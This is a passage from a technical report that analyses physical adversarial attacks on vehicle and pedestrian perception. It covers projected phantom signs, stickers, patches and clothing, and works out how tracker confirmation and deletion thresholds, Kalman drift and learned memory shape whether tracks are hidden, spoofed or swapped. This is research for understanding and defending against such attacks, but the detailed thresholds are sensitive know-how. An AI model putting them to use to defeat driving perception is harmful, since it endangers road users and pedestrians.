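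They measured objects that appeared for much longer than the "few milliseconds" in their abstract. For the Tesla, the team projected stop signs onto a white screen two meters in front of the car. They made 24 videos at 24 frames a second. In the first, the sign appeared for one frame at a time, or about 41 milliseconds, and in each later video it stayed up one frame longer, up to a full second. The car recognized the sign every time it stayed up for more than 416 milliseconds.

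That figure is the time needed for certain recognition, so the shortest display that can work may be shorter. Later summaries are less clear about this. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarizing a *Wired* article, says the Tesla was fooled by images shown for "as little as" 0.42 seconds and the Mobileye by images shown for 0.125 seconds.

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, drove a car fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO past a projected speed-limit sign at about 25 km/h. The unit recognized the sign when it was displayed for 100 milliseconds, and no shorter display worked, probably because of the camera's frame rate. That threshold is approximate, since they mention only "a few experiments" on duration. The sign's color made no difference, but the unit rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried, including a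 triangle and a star.

In the best-known demonstration, a Tesla on autopilot stopped in the middle of a road because of a stop sign in an advertisement. Sources disagree about how long the sign was shown. The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* gives 125 milliseconds. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) gives 500 milliseconds, over nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement played on a 42-inch television on a campus road. The longer figure is more likely right, since the *Wired* summary gives 125 milliseconds as the duration for the Mobileye. But 500 milliseconds is also doubtful, because nine frames last that long only at 18 frames a second. At 24, they would last 375 milliseconds.

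The per-frame score would have been tiny on either figure. If the screen was in the car's view for ten seconds, a sign shown for half a second gives an appearing attack a success rate of 5%, yet the car stopped. Random successes at 5% would almost never confirm a track with H = 6, but the attacker had arranged for these successes to come in one block.

The durations give a rough indication of H. If the Mobileye camera ran at 30 frames a second, 100 milliseconds would be three frames, which matches the smallest H among the trackers in the earlier table. At the same rate, the Tesla's 416 milliseconds would be 12 frames. If a detector finds the phantom in 90% of frames, a tracker with H = 3 would confirm it within 12 frames 99.8% of the time, and a tracker with H = 6 would do so 85% of the time. Perfect recognition after 12 frames therefore fits a small H better, but it also fits H = 6 with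 a more reliable detector. The Tesla may also have handled stop signs with a separate rule instead of the tracker for cars and pedestrians.

These results describe hardware from 2020 or earlier, and the billboard test was a demonstration, not a series of trials. Newer work has moved away from timing. *bAdvertisement* (2022) embeds a road sign in a printed advertisement, and the Mobileye 630 PRO reads it as a real sign. The false sign is visible for as long as the advertisement is, and no value of H filters out a false object that stays in view. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested newer commercial systems, many of which remember a sign's position after detecting it. It concludes that, with this memory, hiding attacks are at least as hard as appearing attacks against a whole sign-recognition system. This agrees with the arithmetic in this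 report, where H hits are usually easier to get than R misses.

### Choosing H

Raising H reduces false objects but delays reports of real ones. If the detector falsely detects an object at the same spot in 10% of frames, the tracker reports a false object there about every 37 seconds with H = 3 and about every ten hours with H = 6.

Raising H, the number of consecutive detections needed to create a track, also delays tracks of real objects, and the delay is longer when the detector misses them more often. If it finds a car in 90% of frames, going from H = 3 to H = 6 delays the track by about 5 frames on average. At 30 frames a second and 35 mph, the car covers less than 3 meters in that time. If the detector finds the car in only 70% of frames, the extra delay is 19 frames, and the car covers nearly 10 meters, about half the 20-meter braking distance that Wang and colleagues give for that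 speed. Detection rates are usually lowest for small, distant objects, which most often lack a track, so a high H causes the longest delays where early warning is most useful.

Raising H is a poor defense against a deliberate phantom. Each time H rises by one, the attacker only has to show the phantom for one more frame, while the average wait for a real but imperfectly detected object grows exponentially. At 30 frames a second, H would have to be 13 to reject every phantom lasting 416 milliseconds. The tracker would then take 29 frames on average, almost a full second, to report a real car that the detector finds in 90% of frames.

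A higher H also helps an attacker who hides objects. If an attack hides an object in 70% of frames from the moment it appears, a tracker with H = 3 takes 51 frames on average to confirm the object, and one with H = 6 takes 1,958. The designer has to decide whether missing a real object is worse than tracking a false one. The paper on the phantom tests suggests that Tesla had a "better safe than sorry" policy, because the car braked for projected objects that its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected. Ignoring a real pedestrian is worse than stopping for a picture of one, so a low H is defensible even though it lets phantoms through.

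Requiring three detections in five frames, instead of three in a row, also involves a tradeoff. A hiding attack that succeeds on 90% of frames from the object's first appearance delays confirmation for 243 frames on average, down from 1,110. But an appearing attack that succeeds on 50% of frames creates a false track in about 7 frames instead of 14.

H can only remove brief errors, and some natural errors last longer. *bAdvertisement* shows a Tesla's system mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. The moon doesn't flicker, so waiting a few more frames would not help.

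Nassi and colleagues propose checking the contents of the box instead. Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, runs four small neural networks on each detected sign to judge its light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it reached a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. It took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, whereas raising H by one adds a delay of at least 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. However, an attacker can also try to fool these networks, and a printed sign doesn't give off the extra light that helps expose a projected one.

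## What happens to position, identity and label while frames are missed or wrong

Counting misses toward R shows only whether a track still exists, and a track that survives an attack can still have the wrong position, identity or label. While the detector misses an object, the tracker must estimate its position, and when detections return, the tracker must decide whether they belong to the same object. A box in the wrong place or with the wrong label can also match a track and corrupt it.

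### Position during a gap

A coasting track moves at its last estimated velocity. If u is the object's position in the image and v its velocity in pixels per frame, the predicted position after T missed frames is

u(t + T) = u(t) + T × v(t)

When detections are missing, an error in the estimated velocity v causes a position error that grows in proportion to the length of the gap. Suppose a tracker follows a car driving ahead at 15 m/s but estimates its speed at 14.5 m/s. While the detector finds the car in every frame, each new box corrects the position and the error hardly matters. After two seconds without a detection, the track is a meter behind the car.

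A change in the object's motion causes larger errors. If the car ahead starts braking at 3 m/s² just as the detections stop, the track is 1.5 meters too far forward after one second and 6 meters after two, so the planner overestimates the gap to the car by the same amount. A tracker with R = 60 at 30 frames a second would keep this track for nearly the whole two seconds, so an attack that fails to delete the track could still contribute to a crash.

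A Kalman filter also stores how uncertain each estimate is, as a variance. Let P_u be the variance of the position, P_v the variance of the velocity and P_uv the covariance of the two errors. Without detections, the variance of the position after T frames is

P_u + 2T × P_uv + T² × P_v + added noise

The added noise allows for changes in speed that the constant-velocity model leaves out. Because of the T² term, uncertainty about velocity soon outweighs the original uncertainty about position.

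*Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) works through a simpler version, in which the velocity is the difference between two position estimates in neighboring frames, each with standard deviation σ. The predicted position after T frames then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 × T × σ. With σ = 1 pixel, a gap of 10 frames gives 14 pixels. For pedestrians near the camera, whose boxes are about 50 pixels wide and 300 tall, that is less than a third of the width, and two such boxes 14 pixels apart sideways still have an IoU of 0.56. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's claim, which uses these pedestrians as its example, that such a gap can shift the estimate by as much as the size of the object.

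A returning detection is more likely to fail to match after a longer gap or when the box is smaller. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rejects any match with an IoU below 0.2. For a purely sideways error, the IoU falls below 0.2 once the error exceeds two thirds of the box's width. Applying that two-thirds limit to the formula from Cao and colleagues gives the chance that a returning detection fails to match.

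| Missed frames | Box 50 pixels wide | Box 20 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 10 | 2% | 35% |
| 20 | 24% | 64% |
| 30 | 43% | 75% |

These percentages are probably too high for objects that move steadily, because a real filter estimates velocity from many frames, not two. They are too low for people who turn or stop during the gap. They also assume that the detector's error in pixels is the same for small and large boxes. The distant objects that a hiding attack targets early in an encounter have the smallest boxes, so they are the most likely to lose their tracks in a short gap.

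### Identity after a gap

If the returning box overlaps the prediction enough, the old track resumes with the same identity, and the interruption counts as a fragmentation. Otherwise, the box starts a new track, and the object gets a new identity.

Suppose H = 3 and R = 30, and the detector misses a car in frames 101 to 110. The box in frame 111 is too far from the old track's predicted position to match it, so it starts a tentative track, which the tracker confirms in frame 113. The old track coasts until frame 130. For 17 frames, the tracker has two tracks for one car, and one of them is in the wrong place.

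During a gap, an object stays in the tracker's output only if the tracker reports coasting tracks. ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames in case the object returns, but leaves it out of the output in the meantime. A hiding attack on such a tracker removes the object from the output at the first miss, whatever the value of R, and R only protects the object's identity. The argument that a large R protects a car from hiding attacks therefore assumes that the planner receives coasting tracks.

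Cao and colleagues observe that an object matched again after a gap is likely to be lost again soon, because the filter's velocity has drifted during the gap. When the object is matched again, their tracker draws a path between the last box before the gap and the first box after it, then reruns the filter along that path as if the detector had found the object there. This corrects the velocity only after a match, so it can't help a returning box that fails to match.

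In a crowd, a hiding attack can separate a person from their track long before the tracker would delete it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, attacked ByteTrack and FairMOT, a tracker that compares people's appearance as well as their positions. They altered the pixels of recorded videos and targeted only people whose boxes overlapped someone else's with an IoU above 0.2. One attack hid the person from the detector for at most 20 frames. It separated the person from the original track in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the tracker and the dataset. Successful attacks needed six to eight frames on average. Random noise separated the person from the track in 3% to 15% of cases.

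Lin and colleagues argue in their introduction that an object's disappearance for a few frames has little effect on its track, because trackers wait around 30 frames before deleting a track. Their own results contradict this for people who overlap, probably because the neighbor's box lies close to the hidden person's predicted position, so the tracker can give the neighbor's detection to the wrong track. The result is little evidence about a stop sign standing alone, which has no such neighbor.

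The attack that Lin and colleagues designed swaps the identities of two overlapping people. It worked in 90% to 96% of cases and needed about four altered frames. The swap can last because of how a tracker like FairMOT remembers appearance. It describes each detected person by a list of numbers, f, and keeps a running average for each track:

a(t) = α × a(t − 1) + (1 − α) × f(t)

If α = 0.9, each new frame supplies a tenth of the track's average appearance. Once a track has switched to the wrong person, that person's appearance makes up 90% of the average after 22 frames, and the average no longer favors switching back. In Lin and colleagues' example, two altered frames caused a swap that lasted until the end of the video. Neither track was deleted, so the count toward R had no effect.

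An identity error does more harm in some systems than in others. A surveillance system that follows one person through a crowd fails if the track moves to someone else. A car whose tracker swaps the identities of two pedestrians ahead still has to brake for both, and the swap matters mainly if the two are moving differently.

### When the detector is unsure

Many older trackers discard every box that scores below 0.5. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as someone walks in front of them, such a tracker counts two misses.

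ByteTrack uses such weak boxes to continue existing tracks by matching in two passes. The first pass compares boxes that score above 0.6 with all the tracks, including lost ones. The second pass compares the weaker boxes with the tracks that are still unmatched, using overlap alone because the appearance of a blurred or half-hidden person is unreliable. The tracker then discards any weak box that matches no track. In the pedestrian example, both weak boxes overlap the predicted position, so the track continues without a miss. To make ByteTrack lose the track, an attack has to remove the box almost entirely or move it away from the predicted position.

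Zhang and colleagues tested the second pass on videos with no attacker. On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian scenes, it produced 159 identity switches, compared with 291 for SORT, which uses the same kind of motion prediction. Adding it to the tracker CenterTrack cut identity switches from 528 to 144. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) extends the same rule to tracking in three dimensions.

The evidence under attack is weaker. On MOT20, a benchmark of dense crowds, the hiding attack that Lin and colleagues tested broke fewer identities on ByteTrack (62%) than on FairMOT (84%). This is consistent with weak boxes keeping some tracks going, but the two trackers also use different detectors, and the experiment didn't test ByteTrack with its second pass turned off.

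The second pass also stops helping once the predicted position has drifted. If an attack hides a pedestrian completely for 20 frames and then only weakens the detections, the weak boxes may no longer overlap the old track's predicted box. They can't start a new track either, so the pedestrian stays out of the tracker's output until a strong detection arrives.

Changes in confidence can make a tracker lose an object's identity even when no box disappears. *ByteTraX* (2026) reports that ByteTrack with its default settings often assigns new identities because it uses confidence to score matches, and recommends giving confidence less weight. Suppose a tracker multiplies overlap by confidence and requires a result of at least 0.2. A box with an overlap of 0.3 matches if its confidence is 0.95 (0.285) and fails if its confidence is 0.65 (0.195). An attack could then break tracks while the detector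 reported the object with a score above 0.6 in every frame. *ByteTraX* studies ordinary fluctuations in confidence and doesn't test such an attack.

### Labels

A misclassification attack leaves the box in place and changes its label, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit". If the tracker copies the label of the latest detection, one wrong frame changes the track's label. If it instead combines labels from many frames, the number of wrong frames needed to change the track's label depends on how it combines them.

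Suppose a tracker receives 100 correct labels and then only wrong ones. The calculations are illustrations, not measurements of a particular driving system.

| Rule for the track's label | Wrong labels in a row needed to change it |
|---|---|
| Latest label | 1 |
| Majority of the last 10 labels | 6 |
| Running average with α = 0.9 | 7 |
| Majority of all labels so far | 101 |

The running average here applies Lin and colleagues' formula for appearance to a label score that starts at 1 for "stop sign". After seven wrong labels, the score has fallen to 0.9^7, or 0.48, and the track switches to the wrong label. At 30 frames a second, this takes less than a quarter of a second. A majority vote over all labels keeps "stop sign" for more than three seconds, but it is just as slow to correct a label that was wrong from the start.

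Voting reduces the effect of weak attacks and increases that of strong ones. With a vote over the last 10 labels and independent frames, an attack that changes the label in 30% of frames makes the track's label wrong about 5% of the time. At a 70% success rate the track's label is wrong 85% of the time, and at 90% it is almost always wrong. With a vote over the whole history, an attack with a success rate below 50% can overturn a long record of correct labels only by luck. A 90% attack needs about 125 frames to overturn 100 correct ones, because every ten frames add about nine wrong votes and one correct vote, a net gain of eight.

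Weighting votes by confidence helps an attacker who can produce very confident errors. If the tracker treats confidence as a probability and multiplies the evidence across frames, a wrong label at 0.99 cancels two correct labels at 0.9, so about 48 such wrong frames would undo 100 correct ones.

Voting only helps if the mislabeled box is matched to the track. Some trackers match a detection only to tracks with the same label. In these trackers, a wrong label counts as a miss for the true track and may start a new track with the false label. The attack then needs R wrong frames in a row to delete the true track and H to confirm the false one. With H = 3 and R = 60, the tracker would have both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign in the same place after three wrong frames, and the car's behavior would depend on how the planner handles the conflict.

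A track's past motion can also expose a wrong label. PercepGuard, a defense that Ma and colleagues tested, predicts an object's class from its track's motion and compares the prediction with the detector's label. An object labeled a pedestrian that moves like a car raises an alarm. The check has no mismatch to detect when the label is right and only the position is false, and the attack by Ma and colleagues evaded it in 98.8% of cases.

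### A wrong box that still matches

Trackers are built to tolerate missing detections, but they have little protection against a false detection in a plausible place. A miss leaves the track's velocity unchanged, but a displaced box that still matches the track alters it, as in the attack by Jia and colleagues.

A filter with fixed gains shows the size of the effect. In each frame, it predicts the position, compares this with the detected position and corrects both estimates:

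```
error        = detected position − predicted position
new position = predicted position + 0.5 × error
new velocity = old velocity + 0.1 × error / (time between frames)
```

Suppose a car is holding its position in its lane, so its sideways velocity is zero, and in one frame the detector reports it 0.3 meters too far to the right. At 30 frames a second, this changes the track's velocity by 0.1 × 0.3 × 30 = 0.9 m/s and its position by 0.15 meters. If the detector then misses the car for two seconds and the tracker keeps coasting, the false velocity moves the track another 1.8 meters to the right, about the width of a car.

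The result depends on R. A tracker that deletes its tracks after 0.3 seconds, as Wang and colleagues report for Baidu Apollo, would move the track only 0.27 meters at this velocity.

The effect of a shifted box also depends on what the detector outputs next. If the correct box returns in the following frame, it still overlaps the prediction and corrects the filter. The false velocity falls to 0.36 m/s after one correct frame and to 0.05 m/s after two. A single shift of 0.3 meters therefore has almost no effect if normal detection resumes immediately. To have a larger effect, the shift has to come before a gap in detections, or the shifts have to be large enough that the correct box no longer matches the prediction.

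Larger shifts explain why Jia and colleagues needed only two or three frames on average. With a minimum IoU of 0.2, a box 1.2 meters to the side of the prediction for a 1.8-meter-wide car still matches. One frame with that shift raises the sideways velocity to 3.6 m/s, but the next prediction is only 0.72 meters off, so the correct box would still match and start to correct the track. A second 1.2-meter shift from the prediction raises the velocity to 7.2 m/s. The next prediction is then 1.56 meters off, and its IoU with the correct box is 0.07, so the match fails. The attack also has to hide the correct box during those frames, because the tracker would otherwise match that box instead.

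Once the match has failed, a false track in the lane can stay there for up to R frames. If the attack makes a car directly ahead seem to move aside, the real car gets a new track after H detections, which takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in most of the trackers described earlier. The obstacle then reappears in the planner's input, but with a poor velocity estimate. If a new track starts at zero velocity, the filter above takes nine frames to get within 10% of the true velocity. A Kalman filter that starts with a large uncertainty would reach that accuracy faster.

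Ma and colleagues tested their version of this attack, ControlLoc, on a real car by displaying it on a 32-inch monitor at the back of the target vehicle. They combined four lateral positions, three kinds of light and six backgrounds into 72 scenarios, filmed five clips of each, and ran Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker on the footage. In 79% of clips on average, the target's detected box no longer matched any track when the attack ended. The rate was 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sun and 73% at night, when the monitor caused glare. Making a roadside car seem to move into the lane worked in 87% of clips, and making a car ahead seem to move out of it worked in 70.5%. The earlier method by Jia and colleagues succeeded in none of the clips. The altered images filled only four frames of an advertisement video, so the attack would look nearly harmless if its score were averaged over the whole encounter.

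These figures measure the loss of the track, and the car in the tests didn't drive itself on the tracker's output. To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues put the false track movements into a simulator running Apollo's full driving software. The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, but its detailed section reports 72.1% and 82.9%. Each set matches an overall average given elsewhere in the paper, so one probably comes from an earlier version of the experiment. Collisions were less common at low speed, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the false track expiring before the car reached the obstacle.

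Other sensors can limit the damage. When Apollo used LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) as its main sensor, it could often correct the error. When it used the camera as its main sensor and combined it with others, the attack still worked in 76.8% of simulated cases. Ma and colleagues didn't test a commercial driving system, and they note that earlier attacks have generally had little effect on commercial cars.

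### Trackers with learned memory

Some newer trackers use track queries instead of a Kalman filter and a separate matching step. A track query is a list of numbers representing one object, which a neural network passes from frame to frame and updates from each new image. The network learns from training videos how much weight to give the past. The arithmetic for R and H assumes a counter that rises and resets by a fixed rule, but these trackers store much of their memory in the track queries instead.

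Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025), in *SEE NO EVIL*, attacked two trackers that follow whatever matches a written description, such as "persons wearing pants". TransRMOT carries over information only from the previous frame, while TempRMOT also keeps a memory of eight frames. The attackers had full access to each network and altered the pixels of one to five consecutive frames. They measured HOTA, a score up to 100 that combines detection and identity accuracy, and the rate of identity switches directly after the attack.

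| Corrupted frames | TransRMOT: HOTA | TempRMOT: HOTA | TransRMOT: immediate switches | TempRMOT: immediate switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.09 | 89.34 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.60 | 59.58 | 47.17% | 7.89% |
| 2 | 44.66 | 45.53 | 71.67% | 28.12% |
| 3 | 34.46 | 39.88 | 78.57% | 26.09% |
| 4 | 33.57 | 37.61 | 89.09% | 42.86% |
| 5 | 36.69 | 35.33 | 86.44% | 23.81% |

The longer memory prevented many identity switches, especially after a single bad frame, but HOTA still dropped. TempRMOT lost 30 points after one corrupted frame and TransRMOT lost 22, and after five corrupted frames TempRMOT's lead was gone. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that a brief attack leaves enough clean frames in memory to correct the error, while a longer one replaces them with corrupted frames. All the numbers come from one video sequence and one description, so small differences between them mean little.

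HOTA can drop sharply because objects are given new identities, even if the tracker still detects them. HOTA is roughly the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy. If one bad frame gave every object a new identity halfway through its track and did no other damage, association accuracy would halve and HOTA would fall by about 29%. TransRMOT's score would drop from 73 to about 52, close to the 50.60 that Bouzidi and colleagues measured. Their one-frame result could therefore be mostly due to new identities, which are a more serious problem for a system that must follow one person than for a car that must avoid everyone.

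They also varied the length of TempRMOT's memory under what they describe as a two-frame attack. HOTA rose from 43.06 with a two-frame memory to 58.04 with an eight-frame memory. However, for the same sequence and the normal eight-frame memory, the table above gives 45.53 under a two-frame attack and 59.58 under a one-frame attack. The memory test may therefore have corrupted only one frame, in which case it is evidence only about the briefest attacks.

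Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, attacked five pedestrian trackers that pass queries from frame to frame. One attack fills the tracker's limited query slots with false objects, so that real ones lose their places. Another corrupts the stored queries so that they no longer resemble the objects they stand for. In an example with the tracker MeMOTR, they altered only frame 10. The tracker had dropped every track by frame 11 and started new ones only in frame 25, although the frames in between were clean. At 30 frames a second, that is about half a second without any tracked pedestrians.

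Over whole benchmarks, attacks that altered one frame at a time cut HOTA by up to about 30 points. On MOT20, MOTRv2's HOTA fell from 59.56 to 29.64, and its detection accuracy fell from 44.74 to 24.98. A 15-frame outage is too short to cut detection accuracy nearly in half over a video of several hundred frames, so either some outages lasted far longer than the one in the example or the attack was used more than once per video. Unless we know which, it is hard to estimate how much lasting damage a single altered frame does on average.

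Attacks designed for older trackers work unevenly on trackers with memory. The method from Jia and colleagues, which exploits a Kalman filter, barely affected MOTRv2 on MOT20, where HOTA fell from 59.56 to 58.27. On MOT17 it cut the earlier tracker MOTR's HOTA from 58.63 to 46.08, almost the same effect as the new attacks had. A simpler, older attack that floods the detector with false boxes did as much damage to MOTRv2 on MOT20 as the best new one. Designing an attack around the memory was therefore necessary for some of these trackers but not all.

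In a conventional tracker, a false velocity from one shifted box carries over to later frames, so Bouzidi and colleagues are only partly right that these trackers are better at containing errors because they match each frame independently. But the false track ends after R frames without a match, and an engineer can look up R, whereas a learned memory has no comparable limit that an engineer can know in advance.

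The consecutive-frame calculation therefore doesn't carry over. Part of the reasoning may still hold, because a network that combines several frames can smooth out an isolated error, as TempRMOT's low rate of immediate identity switches suggests. But no fixed number of frames guarantees that a track is safe, and one frame was enough to do serious damage when the attacker targeted the memory.

Both studies assumed an attacker who knows the network completely and can alter pixels anywhere in the image. In the 2026 work, computing the change took about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, which is far too slow for live video. The physical versions, which imitate camera blur from sound waves and colored stripes from electromagnetic interference, were only simulated. They lasted three frames and usually did less damage; MeMOTR's score on MOT17 fell from 67.35 to about 58. Neither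 study tested a printed patch that hides one object, so they don't show how many missed frames such a patch would need against a tracker with learned memory.

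## Why successful attack frames come in blocks

The waiting times given so far mostly assume independent frames, but conditions change very little from one frame to the next. A car driving at 30 km/h moves 28 centimeters in a thirtieth of a second, so a stop sign 20 meters ahead grows by about 1.4% in the image, and the light usually changes even less. Whether a patch fools the detector or fails in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next.

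### Conditions that change slowly

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) put printed stickers on a real stop sign to hide it from a detector, and printed a poster to make a detector report a stop sign that wasn't there. They filmed both by phone from 5 to 25 meters away. The stickers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 meters, but in only 70% between 10 and 15. On a cloudy day, the poster worked in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 meters and less reliably from farther away. An approaching car passes through these distances in order, so a hiding attack succeeds mostly at the start of the approach and an appearing attack mostly at the end.

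Some patches work only within a narrow range of distances. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patches that make the detector report a false box on the wearer's body. One worked between 0.8 and 3.1 meters from the camera. A person who walks toward the camera from 10 meters away, at 1.4 meters a second, spends about 49 frames in that range. If the patch works throughout the range and nowhere else, its per-frame success rate over the walk is about 24%, but all the successes form a single run of 49 frames. If each frame instead had an independent 24% chance of success, only about 3% of such walks would contain a run of six or more.

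Angle and posture have similar effects. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 meters and from straight ahead, and less well from 30 degrees to the side. Huang and colleagues filmed people in their adversarial clothing and found that the detector recognized them in 9% of frames when they stood still and 36% when they walked. If frames within each posture were independent, a tracker with H = 3 would need 55 seconds on average to confirm the standing person and about one second to confirm the walking one. Someone who stops at a curb and then crosses would therefore be hidden for a long stretch while waiting and become visible to the tracker after starting to walk.

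### The dispute over moving cameras

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a physical attack would keep working as the camera moved. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that an altered stop sign fools a detector only from certain distances. In one test, the researchers photographed printed signs altered by an iterative method. The detector found these signs 45% as often as unaltered prints at half a meter, and 96% as often at 1.5 meters. They then drove a camera car toward altered signs on a real post. In the one misreading they describe, the detector called the sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. They concluded that a rolling majority vote over frames would be enough protection.

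Their video ran at two frames a second. If the two misread frames were consecutive, they were half a second apart, or 15 frames at the usual 30 frames a second. A detector that failed throughout that interval would have caused enough misses to delete a track at R = 6, if the tracker ignores boxes with the wrong label.

Later that year, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, three of the same researchers reported patterns that did fool detectors (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They found that the patterns worked across whole digital video sequences, though only with large changes to the image, and that some worked as physical objects.

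Zhao and colleagues ran road tests with a phone mounted in a car that started 25 meters from the sign or poster and drove past it. On a straight road, the hiding attack succeeded in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. At a crossroads where the car turned left, it succeeded in 64% and 60% at those speeds. The appearing attack succeeded in 63% to 81% of frames. These results countered the claim that movement by itself defeats an attack, but they are per-frame scores.

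The car's speed had little effect on the scores but a large effect on the number of frames. At 30 frames a second, a 25-meter approach lasts 450 frames at 6 km/h and 90 at 30 km/h. If the attack works between two fixed distances, the run of misses at 30 km/h is a fifth as long as at 6 km/h, even though the percentage of frames missed is the same.

Zhao and colleagues also published direct evidence that successes cluster. They filmed videos while moving from 25 meters to 1 meter from the sign, and reported the success rate over the whole video and over its best 100 consecutive frames at distances beyond 10 meters. Their red-tinted stickers hid the sign from YOLOv3 outdoors in 30% of 738 frames, but in 81% of the best 100. Against another detector, Faster R-CNN, the rates were 31.2% and 70%. If each frame had an independent 30% chance of success, even the best 100-frame window would almost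 never exceed 50%.

How such a window affects a track depends on the camera's speed. The 738-frame video lasted about 25 seconds, so the camera moved at walking pace and covered about 3.3 meters in 100 frames. A car at 30 km/h would cover the same distance in 12 frames. Twelve consecutive misses are enough to delete a track at R = 6 but far too few at R = 60.

### A model with two states

A simple way to describe clustered frames is a two-state chain, in which the chance of success depends only on whether the previous frame was a success. Let a be the chance that a success follows a success, and b the chance that a failure follows a failure. Over a long video,

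share of successful frames = (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

average run of successes = 1 / (1 − a)

Suppose a successful frame is followed by another success with probability a, and a failed frame by another failure with probability b. If frames are independent and the attack succeeds on 90% of them, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and runs of success average 10 frames. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.91, the success rate is still 90%, but runs of success average 100 frames and runs of failure about 11. The chance that the 29 frames after a successful frame are all successes is 0.9^29, or about 5%, in the independent case and 0.99^29, or about 75%, in the clustered case.

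The table gives the chance that a hiding attack with a 90% success rate deletes a confirmed track within 60 frames, assuming the encounter begins at a typical moment. The first frame is therefore a success 90% of the time.

| Average run of successes | R = 6 | R = 30 | R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 frames (independent) | over 99% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 20 frames | over 99% | 51% | 4% |
| 100 frames | over 99% | 87% | 50% |

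When a tracker deletes a track after only a few consecutive misses (a small R), clustering hardly matters, because an attack with a 90% success rate soon produces six misses in a row. With a large R, clustering matters more than the success rate. Suppose R = 60 and the object stays in view for 120 frames. An attack with a 30% success rate whose successful frames come in runs averaging 100 deletes the track in 27% of encounters. An attack with a 90% success rate that succeeds or fails independently on each frame does so in only 1.3%, so ranking the two by per-frame success alone puts the less harmful attack first.

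The chain also shows that clustering makes it harder for an attacker to keep a new object from getting a track. With runs of 100 frames, a tracker with H = 6 confirms the object within 60 frames in about a third of encounters, compared with one in 20,000 when frames are independent.

The chain is still a simplification because it gives the attack the same probability of switching between success and failure at every moment. When distance causes the switch, it happens at roughly the same place on every approach. For example, an attack that works only beyond 20 meters will fail at 15 meters every time. Such an attack may delete the track in nearly every encounter or in nearly none, and a figure such as 50% would describe neither case.

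Using the chain requires two numbers, but most papers publish only one. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) provides part of the missing information by reporting the longest continuous time that a pedestrian with a patch on the chest goes undetected.

### Clothing trained to produce long runs

The serial-frame loss that Huang and colleagues used to train their clothing works on rendered sequences of eight consecutive frames. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and this one measures the weighted share of frames in which the detector still finds the person. The weight of frame t is

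α^(T − t) × (1 + λ × streak)

where T is the number of frames in the sequence, α is a factor that discounts earlier frames, λ sets how much streaks count, and "streak" is the number of consecutive misses just before frame t. In the actual training, each miss counts as a value between 0 and 1, so that the optimizer can follow small improvements.

Suppose α and λ are both 1 and the detector finds the person in one of the eight frames. A detection in the first frame has a weight of 1 out of a total of 29, so the loss is 0.03. A detection in the last frame has a weight of 8 out of 36, so the loss is 0.22, although both leave a run of seven misses. A detection in the fourth frame leaves runs of only three and four misses, but its loss is 0.20, slightly less than for the last frame. The loss therefore rewards long runs only loosely. It also gives no direct reward for runs longer than eight frames,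 and many values of R are larger than that.

When Huang and colleagues added this term alone to a basic version of the attack, per-frame success against YOLOv5n rose from 82.75% to 85.41%, the largest gain from any one component. The experiments don't isolate the term's effect on run length.

Another comparison suggests the streak term isn't essential. The attack succeeded in 65.84% of cases against Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines information from several frames. An older adversarial T-shirt, designed without the streak term, reached 64.61%. With no attack, the detector failed in 36.01% of cases.

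#### Frame scores and run lengths

The clothing's 89.71% success rate against YOLOv2 comes from separate rendered images, so it gives no information about runs of successful frames. Huang and colleagues describe a test set of 3,696 such images, but no whole number of successes out of 3,696 rounds to 89.71%, whereas 471 out of 525 does. The rate may therefore come from a smaller set.

They measured runs separately, in a simulated intersection with a camera 4.5 meters above the ground. The median of about 11 missed frames and the maximum of about 29 given earlier are for the longest unbroken run in each sequence. At 30 frames a second, that is roughly 0.4 seconds and just under one second. The detector's mean confidence fell to 0.22, compared with about 0.42 under AdvReal, a rival clothing attack that caused shorter interruptions.

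These figures should be compared with the longest run that independent frames would produce, which grows with the length of the video, rather than with the median run of 7 at a 90% success rate. At that rate, independent frames give a median longest run of 11 in a 17-frame clip and about 20 in a 60-frame clip. Huang and colleagues don't state the length of their sequences in the main text. Unless the clips were very short, either the runs were no longer than chance would produce at a 90% success rate, or the success rate at the intersection was well below 89.71%. The result shows that the clothing can cause runs of 11 to 29 misses, but not that the training made them longer.

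#### Results on four trackers

Huang and colleagues also tested four trackers with no attack, with their clothing attack, and with AdvReal. DeepSORT adds appearance matching to SORT, and QDTrack relies more heavily on learned appearance. SiamRPN++ uses no detector and follows an object by searching for an image of it. Each cell below gives the values for the three conditions in that order.

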